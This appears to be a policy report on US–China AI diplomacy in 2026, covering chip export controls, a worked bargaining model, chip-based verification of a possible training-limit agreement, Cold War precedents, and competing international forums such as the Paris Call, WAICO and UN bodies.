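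In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also defended the new limits on renting chips. He saw no conflict between these positions and the military agreement, which he said had nothing to do with competition. That may well be true of a promise to keep a human involved, but it would be harder to argue for an agreement to slow the training of new models, since that would directly affect who stays ahead.

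### Whether the November round took place

By early December neither government had publicly confirmed a second round of the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council as saying the next exchange would take place "in" November and the White House as saying "by" November. China's commerce ministry had given the end of November as the deadline. Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions a separate round.

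The commerce ministry announced the September dialogue within days. It also publicised the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, part of the same trade mechanism, which officials held by video on 13 November. The lack of any announcement about an AI round therefore suggests that it was delayed, though the two sides might have met quietly or might count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. It's too early to conclude that the dialogue has ended, since delays of a few weeks are common in diplomacy.

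Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters' report of Bessent's interview lists the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting. AI is not on the list, though the leaders could still discuss it.

The truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If nobody extends it, the American ownership rule and China's rare-earth controls could both return. The officials who lead the AI dialogue would then be in the middle of a dispute over minerals and chips, which would make the dialogue harder than it has been so far. Existing data centres abroad have until 17 February to comply with the November chip rule, so its effects will appear after the Miami meeting.

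### How much the dates can show

Chip controls do not always prevent talks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the US issued one set of chip rules, and Xi discussed AI with Trump three days after another. When China retaliated in December 2024 and October 2025, it restricted mineral exports but did not renounce anything it had said about AI.

But the timing of the talks depended heavily on the yearly summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Biden and Xi's meetings near San Francisco in 2023 and in Lima in 2024, and Trump and Xi's meetings in Busan and Shenzhen, all took place around it. The two presidents would probably have met each autumn regardless of what BIS did. When the official account of a meeting mentions AI, it therefore shows only that neither side objected to the controls strongly enough to leave the subject out.

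The 28 months without a confirmed round of talks, from May 2024 to September 2026, are also hard to interpret. During that time, BIS restricted memory and blocked the H20, but abandoned the diffusion rule and allowed H200 sales. The United States also changed presidents and fought a tariff war with China. Talks resumed after both the H200 decision and Mythos, which fits either the idea that easing the controls helps or the idea that frightening models help. Two confirmed rounds are too few to separate these explanations.

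The agreements also require too little to show much about what the export controls might be preventing. None requires either country to delay a model, admit an inspector or limit the computing power used in training. Two rivals can promise to warn each other of accidents while one restricts the other's access to chips, but they would need far more trust to accept limits on training. There is no record of a serious attempt to negotiate such limits.

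The two columns in the table are also not independent, because the same leaders decide both. A president who wants a good summit may approve chip sales and AI talks around the same time, making it look as though one caused the other. Officials below the presidents handle both issues too. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department helped direct the November chip rule. He Lifeng leads China's side and presents its complaints about American restrictions. If the dialogue stalls in 2027, it will be difficult to tell whether the cause was the chip rule or a general dispute over trade.

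## Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

The diplomatic record cannot settle whether chip controls make an agreement on AI more likely, so people argue from their assumptions about how rivals bargain. The answer also depends on the kind of agreement. Just before Xi's September visit to Washington, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely, but that cooperation on its most dangerous risks was possible. The two governments then announced an incident channel while the chip rules stayed in force, so the controls evidently don't prevent modest agreements. They matter more for an agreement that would limit how each country trains its frontier models.

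### The American lead as leverage

In Beijing on 14 May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China could hold "wholesome" talks on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the talks would be happening if China were that far ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent also spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI and then spreading them to the world.

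Bessent was talking about the lead and not about chip controls. An argument for the controls needs a few more steps:

1. China comes to the table because it is behind and worries about what stronger American models can do.
2. China would lose interest if it caught up.
3. Chip controls keep China behind.
4. The controls therefore make an agreement more likely.

Chinese worries about Anthropic's Mythos model suggest that being behind in AI makes China more willing to talk. The evidence that chip controls keep China behind is weaker, because the controls have held back its computing power much more clearly than its models.

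The weakest claim is that China would lose interest if it caught up. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, says Beijing at first rebuffed the administration on AI safety, partly because it was unhappy about export controls. He says it agreed to talks after deciding that they had little downside and that the world expected the two powers to show leadership. The United States was ahead the whole time, so its lead alone can't explain why China changed its mind.

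A lead can also make the leader less interested in a deal. Gewirtz says senior officials in Trump's second administration at first mocked AI safety and did not want talks, although American models were ahead. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that believes this will find it hard to sign anything that lets China catch up. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place.

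Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Paul Triolo doubts that such threats work. In DigiChina's forum on the May summit, he called "escalate to de-escalate" a dead end that had caused collateral damage "without creating stable leverage". Events in October 2025 support him. China answered an American rule with rare-earth controls, and Washington then suspended the rule.

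Some supporters of controls value the American lead over China because it gives developers time for safety work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he worried about a race in which the two countries were equally matched. In September 2026, he called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) explains how the two positions are compatible. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely obey them only if China slows down too.

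Chip controls could partly take the place of an agreement if they gave the United States enough of a lead to slow its own development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far shorter. Lifland's group of forecasters proposes that the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the negotiations fail.

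### What a lead does to a bargain

The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries are racing to build the most powerful AI, and winning is worth 100 to either of them. Each would lose 200 in a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance of happening if both race and a 2% chance if both hold back. The leader has an 80% chance of winning a race. If both hold back, they divide the 100, perhaps through quotas on computing power or shared access to the best models.

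| | Value to the leader | Value to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.9 × 80 − 20 = 52 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |
| Both restrain, 50–50 split | 0.98 × 50 − 4 = 45 | 0.98 × 50 − 4 = 45 |
| Both restrain, 75–25 split | 0.98 × 75 − 4 = 69.5 | 0.98 × 25 − 4 = 20.5 |

In the top row, 0.9 is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the 20 subtracted at the end is the 10% chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss of 200. The leader refuses an equal split because racing is worth 52 to it and the split only 45. But any split that gives the leader between about 57% and 98% is better for both sides than racing.

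If the two were evenly matched, racing would be worth 25 to each, and both would accept any share between about 30% and 70%. That range is as wide as it is when one side leads, so a lead changes the terms of a deal without ruling one out. But once the leader's chance of winning passes about 72%, it would rather race than accept an equal share. If chip controls pushed the odds past that point, China would have to choose between an unequal deal and no deal.

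Rivals can still fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this happens mainly when each side has private information about its own strength and reason to exaggerate it, or when neither can be sure the other will keep its word.

If the laggard puts its own chance of winning at 70% while the leader still puts its own at 80%, the laggard will want at least 48% and the leader at least 57%. These shares add up to 105%, so no split can satisfy both. American and Chinese experts disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes Bessent saying the Chinese are "substantially behind us", then cites a benchmark on which the best American model led by only 2.7%.

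Distrust can also undermine an agreement. A 60–40 split is worth about 55 to the leader. If the leader sees a 5% chance that the laggard will secretly race and win, leaving the leader with no prize and a 10% risk of catastrophe, that value drops to about 51, and the leader would rather race. A bigger share or a reliable way to catch cheating would make the leader willing to agree again.

Expected changes in power are harder to deal with. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of the controls would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six to 12 times what Chinese companies have. By 2030 the advantage could be from five to 17 times, depending on how many chips China makes itself. Chinese leaders who expect an advantage near the low end have reason to wait for better terms. The same expectation gives an American president reason to race now, because China cannot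 make a binding promise not to ask for more once it is stronger.

### Whether controls destroy trust

Chinese officials and scholars say that chip controls undermine the trust an agreement would need. They argue, roughly, that a limit on training would require China to stop while it is behind and to believe that the United States would stop too. But American officials openly want to keep China behind and use chip controls to do it. Chinese leaders would therefore suspect that a proposed limit was another way to hold China back, and would refuse it.

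In his September essay, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down and Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei does not speak for the US government, but China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted China's cooperation would eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead.

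The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. This is reasonable, since Chinese companies can tell whether their chips have arrived but not whether an American promise about AI risk is sincere. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims more broadly that competition between the United States and China has impeded an international framework for safe AI.

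China has nevertheless kept talking about coordination while the controls have been in force. Most of the Chinese statements favouring coordination that MIRI collected date from after October 2022. Within days of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The newspaper says Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027 and is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule.

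None of this required much trust. Xi can hold back retaliation for his own reasons, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI will work. A limit on AI training would require much more trust, because China would have to let foreigners check its data centres.

Lifting the controls would not create that trust by itself, since Americans have suspicions of their own. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations think China joins AI talks to delay a technological split and gain time to catch up, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). One of them, Chris McGuire, wants to tighten controls while the talks go on. Evasion of the controls also makes Americans more suspicious. In September, a report about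 the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker added to the uncertainty over the summit (Pao, *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, 2026).

### Trading chips for safety commitments

If China resents the controls, the United States could offer to relax them in return for commitments on safety. This would work only if China wanted access to the chips and offered commitments that Washington valued more than the advantage the United States would give up. Washington would also need a way to withdraw access if China cheated.

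In May 2026, the Fudan researchers expected the talks to cover both export controls and the governance of models, because trade negotiators had taken over AI. But in September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the controls on these are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

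Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, had predicted in July that the United States would not give way on anything China cared about and that the talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses" (Asia Times, 2026).

Washington has already sold some of the chip access it might have traded in negotiations with China. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that the revenue-sharing deal of August 2025 was with Nvidia and AMD. China therefore promised nothing in return.

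A more serious difficulty is that China may not want what the United States is offering. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States got little in return for allowing sales of H200 chips, which China "doesn't even want". Beijing has since kept most of them out of the mainland.

Beijing might respond differently to a better offer. The Fudan researchers say it is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Beijing would probably value chipmaking equipment far more than H200s, especially the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML has been barred from selling to China since 2019. But trading such equipment for a promise would be a poor deal, because China could keep using the machines after breaking the promise.

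Rented computing power is easier to take back than chips that have been sold. Rhodium Group estimates that if Chinese companies could rent American chips through the big American cloud companies, the American advantage in computing power would fall from sevenfold in 2027 to either fivefold or threefold by 2030, depending on China's own chip production. The United States could, for example, approve such access for three months at a time, on condition that Chinese developers test their models for biological and cyber risks before publishing the weights. Washington would like being able to end the arrangement at any time, but Beijing might refuse it for that reason.

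AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that Washington tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own, keeping the American advantage at a fixed level. This would make a concession on chip controls less risky for the United States, but also less attractive to China.

### Using chips to check an agreement

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make those chips or the memory and machinery they require. Governments that knew where the chips were could therefore tell who was able to train such a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this in proposing a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the number of operations used in training. Because the parties don't trust each other, they would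 track AI chips and verify how their owners used them.

Counting chips limits how much training can be done in secret. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors looking for training on that scale could ignore most small data centres.

They could combine several methods:

- Factories would record the serial number of every advanced chip, and owners would report each sale, move or breakdown.
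- Satellites would look for large data centres by their cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Horinger. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cap on new data centres in gigawatts of power, which would be crude but fairly easy to check this way.
- Inspectors would visit sites and check serial numbers at random. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
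- Operators would keep records of each training job, so that inspectors could rerun short pieces of it and compare the results.
- The chips would confirm their own location.

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal can't travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 750 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away.

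A slow answer proves little, because the network may have caused the delay. A thief might also manage to copy the key. And the check cannot show whether a customer in Beijing is using a chip in Singapore, so inspectors would need the other methods too.

The export controls may do little to help an agreement. They have kept the most advanced chipmaking outside China and given Washington a reason to track chips, but they also push Chinese buyers towards smugglers and Huawei. Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, according to the Fudan researchers. A register of Nvidia's chips would not include any of these, so China would have to open its own factories to inspectors for them to be counted.

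Even American chips are hard to track. The US government added Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, after months of delay.

Supporters of controls can reply that Chinese factories still produce far less computing power than Nvidia's suppliers, so hidden domestic chips would not yet allow large-scale cheating. That argument weakens as Huawei's output grows. If the aim is to keep China's chip supply easy to count, selling it chips with location checks might work better than refusing to sell them.

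### The dispute over back doors in the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to enter or control it. The regulator published no evidence, but it cited calls by American legislators for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. That May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad.

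Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches". Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December Nvidia said it had built optional location software. This might reassure honest customers, but a smuggler would not install it.

A location check doesn't have to be a back door, because a chip can sign a random number without revealing its owner's data or letting anyone switch the chip off. But Chinese engineers would find it hard to confirm that the software inside an American chip does nothing else. The Fudan researchers say the requirement to test H200s in the United States raised similar fears of tampering.

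The accusation may also have been convenient, since it gave Beijing a security reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. The dispute matters for an agreement because treaty inspectors would need much the same location checks that Washington wants for catching smugglers. If Chinese companies first encounter these checks as part of American export controls, they will probably regard them as spying. China would have more reason to accept a system that its own engineers could examine, that could not disable a chip, and that also covered data centres in the United States.

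### Agreements between Cold War rivals

The Cold War shows that rivals can limit weapons while denying each other technology. For more than 40 years, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc. During that time Washington and Moscow banned most kinds of nuclear test (1963), limited missiles and missile defences (1972), and agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles (1987).

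In 1987 Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had broken CoCom's export rules by selling the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev still signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December.

These treaties also offer models for verification. In 1972 each side relied mainly on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the 1987 treaty, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

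The comparison with chips is imperfect because the Soviet Union built its own missiles and warheads. CoCom made Soviet industry less capable, but it did not control the supply of the weapons that the treaties limited. American controls restrict the supply of the chips that an AI agreement would ration, so Chinese leaders could see a treaty as making those controls permanent.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer parallel. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to end its weapons program before it had built a bomb. It refused, and tested its first bomb in 1949.

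Some people in Beijing draw a different lesson from this history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls reminding a counterpart there how long Washington and Moscow took after the Cuban missile crisis to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that things had turned out badly for the Soviets.

### Who profits from each position

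Many people in this debate have money at stake. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20% to about 5%. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, was among those who think tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Huawei benefits when either government keeps Nvidia out of China.

Anthropic supports export controls. Its paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the controls have protected their advantage in computing power. But Anthropic also competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in response to an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was preparing to go public and telling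 investors about a $30 trillion market.

A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. Outsiders can test some of these claims by watching whether Huawei's output grows and whether Chinese models fall further behind. It is much harder to test whether the controls make Chinese leaders less willing to sign an agreement, because the officials who say so also want the controls lifted.

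## China, the United States and Europe in wider international forums

An agreement to limit frontier training would need to include more governments than those of China and the United States. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and Chinese companies rent many of the chips they use in Southeast Asia. Governments have signed several declarations on AI since 2023, but China, the United States and Europe have rarely all signed the same one.

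### Who signed what

| Text | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Many countries |
| American political declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Yes | Most countries |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | EU, Britain, France, Germany and others |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | No | Yes | Many countries |
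| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | EU and most members, but not Britain |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | No | No | Britain, France, Germany and others |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | EU, Britain and others |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and, on one list, Britain |

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that Vice President JD Vance made clear at the summit that the American priority was winning the AI race and that safety concerns were a hindrance. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security.

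A year later the United States signed the summit text in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries. The text was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, so signing it was little evidence that the United States had changed its mind about global rules. The American delegation used the summit to promote American chips and software. Yao (2026) observes in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report, that both the Paris and New Delhi summits had moved away from safety towards development and investment. Both drew more signatories than Bletchley, where the subject was catastrophic harm and only 28 countries signed.

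China and the United States seem readier to make promises about military AI to each other than at international conferences, perhaps because neither wants to accept a limit that its main rival has not. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed almost the same principle. In February 2026 neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at A Coruña in Spain, though 35 of the 85 countries attending did. That November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

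### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to develop common methods for testing frontier models, focusing on cyberattacks, CBRN misuse and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to warn each other about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

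In the Paris Call, developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA called the declaration weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. Stanciuc counts six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Canada's government said the declaration was open to new signatories and that it would update the list, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Later signatures could explain the extra countries, but not the missing company. Neither list includes Germany or the EU itself.

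Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. The signatories committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage. The US administration relies on voluntary accords and would have had trouble agreeing to either commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed anyway, while Google and Meta did not.

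China's absence probably had more to do with the forum than with the text, since TC260's own framework lists the same dangers. The signatories built on the work of the G7, a group of rich democracies, and on a network of government testing institutes that China did not help to found. China's complaint that month about "small circles" in AI is consistent with this explanation, although it came in answer to a question about a different declaration.

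### WAICO

China has set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech there, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Serbia.

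Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists all 37 members. They include no EU countries, nor the United States, Britain, India or Japan. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, but national figures add up to about 40%, including 17% from China alone.

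Under the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC describes three priorities:

- helping members build up skills and gain access to AI;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers;
- supporting the UN's work on AI.

The members also plan to harmonise technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Neither account mentions a power to inspect developers, test models or overrule a member.

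China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, issued an AI Development Cooperation Action Plan around the time of the launch. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, highlights its promise of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South". China's internet regulator, the CAC, issued an initiative on governing AI agents that includes a section on respecting different systems of governance. Costigan thinks such offers matter to countries without frontier laboratories,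 but she doubts that Beijing would honour them when they conflict with its political interests. For instance, Taiwan is building a language model on local data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models, and Beijing is unlikely to support that.

So far, WAICO seems to mainly provide development aid. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová calls it a container for activities that China already runs with individual countries. She adds that the organisation presents safety and governance largely as giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. A country can gain those capabilities without learning how to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

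Safety is most likely to enter WAICO's work through standards. Blablová suggests that the organisation could make AI safer by encouraging stricter testing of Chinese models, which are spreading quickly in these countries and often fail to resist jailbreaks. Standards could also spread China's political tests abroad. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the same collection that training officials and setting standards gradually shape what governments accept as good practice, even if WAICO never replaces an existing body.

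### The UN panel, the Dialogue and Guterres's deadline

China calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, yet it founded WAICO outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. Basu reconciles the two by predicting that China will use WAICO to form a common position among its members and then take it to the UN. China has already worked this way. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and development, which passed by consensus, and it leads, with Zambia, a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies.

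UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and saying that every nation needs a seat at the table.

The UN has two new AI bodies, neither of which can bind countries or companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, including Americans and Chinese, who assess the evidence on the risks and benefits of non-military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

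In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The UN's voting rules help to explain both countries' preferences. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority, and China has courted them for years. China also has a veto in the Security Council. Caster adds that China prefers talks among governments to forums that include companies and campaign groups. No member can keep China out of the UN, whereas the G7 excludes it.

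Washington sees the same features as drawbacks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to take central control of AI. The leading developers are mostly American, so a global limit on frontier models would restrict American companies first. Basu notes that the diplomatic part of Trump's AI Action Plan is limited to countering Chinese influence in these bodies. That is hard to do from outside them, and he argues that the American retreat has given China an opportunity.

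Biological weapons may be an exception to the disagreement between China and the United States. Trump and a senior State Department official have both supported using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no binding verification system. Concordia AI sees possible common ground between this position and that of Xiao Xi of Jilin University, who wants the UN to lead on biological risks from AI.

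On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Trump had rejected "robust regulation" four days earlier. The deadline would be ambitious even with American support, because member states took 17 months to appoint the scientific panel's members after agreeing to create it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to complete the work.

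### How chip controls enter these forums

Chinese officials and scholars present unequal access to computing power as a governance problem in itself. Yao argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the world's chips, data and models, and that export controls and technology alliances leave smaller countries with fewer choices. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reduces the issue to two paths: WAICO and open-source models, or American export controls.

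This contrast makes China look better than it should. In a poor country such as Ethiopia or Zambia, shortages of money and electricity probably limit computing power far more than American export licences do. China also has few chips to offer, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home.

China can offer other countries its models. Yao gives the example of Malaysia, where the company Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese AI chips and a national laboratory has adapted Zhipu's models for local use. A government that downloads open weights avoids paying an American company for access, but it still has to obtain the hardware to run them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, sees a cost for China too, because a company that gives its weights away cannot charge much for them.

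The November 2026 rule gave China a new example to support its argument by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule was likely to hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The owners of those data centres could also lose customers.

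Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO. Singapore was not spared even though it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the AI supply chain. Other governments deciding between the two groups may take this into account.

Singapore reacted cautiously. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). The government called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It was discussing the details with American officials. Reactions from the other four governments are harder to find.

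### Whether rival forums get in the way

Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects Western countries to see WAICO as an attempt to export Chinese standards. Hao warns in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that this could split regulation further and pressure developing countries to choose between rival systems.

The membership lists support this worry. None of the nine governments on the Dutch list for the Paris Call is among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC names. In 2023, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, all now in WAICO, signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside Britain, France and Japan.

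Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a leader of CnAISDA, is more hopeful. He told Eco-Business that China would welcome the United States into its training work for developing countries, and he dismissed the idea that such aid would impose Chinese values. Even Hao thinks Southeast Asian countries could benefit from having two suppliers compete for them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China doubts that WAICO will matter much until a broader range of countries joins, because China's earlier organisations for governing technology have had little success.

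The better argument for the separate forums is that their members are preparing some of the same tools. The Paris signatories want a common classification of incidents and a shared public collection of testing methods. A year earlier, an expert committee of China's World Internet Conference, led by Yi Zeng and Cambridge University's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had proposed shared testing tools and cross-border early warnings. Concordia AI reports that the committee objected to how few countries took part in existing joint tests and wanted the UN to widen participation. If each group defines a serious incident in roughly the same way, negotiators could later connect the two systems without starting again.

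Rival forums probably do little harm to a narrow deal between the United States and China, since both governments prefer to negotiate such deals directly. The forums could do more damage to an agreement that relied on counting chips. Inspectors would need access to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, whose governments might hesitate to grant it if they thought the inspections served one bloc against the other.

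Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, as well as Brazil and Indonesia. A shared definition of a serious AI incident would be a realistic first proposal for the G20, because no government would have to give up chips or slow its own developers to accept it.
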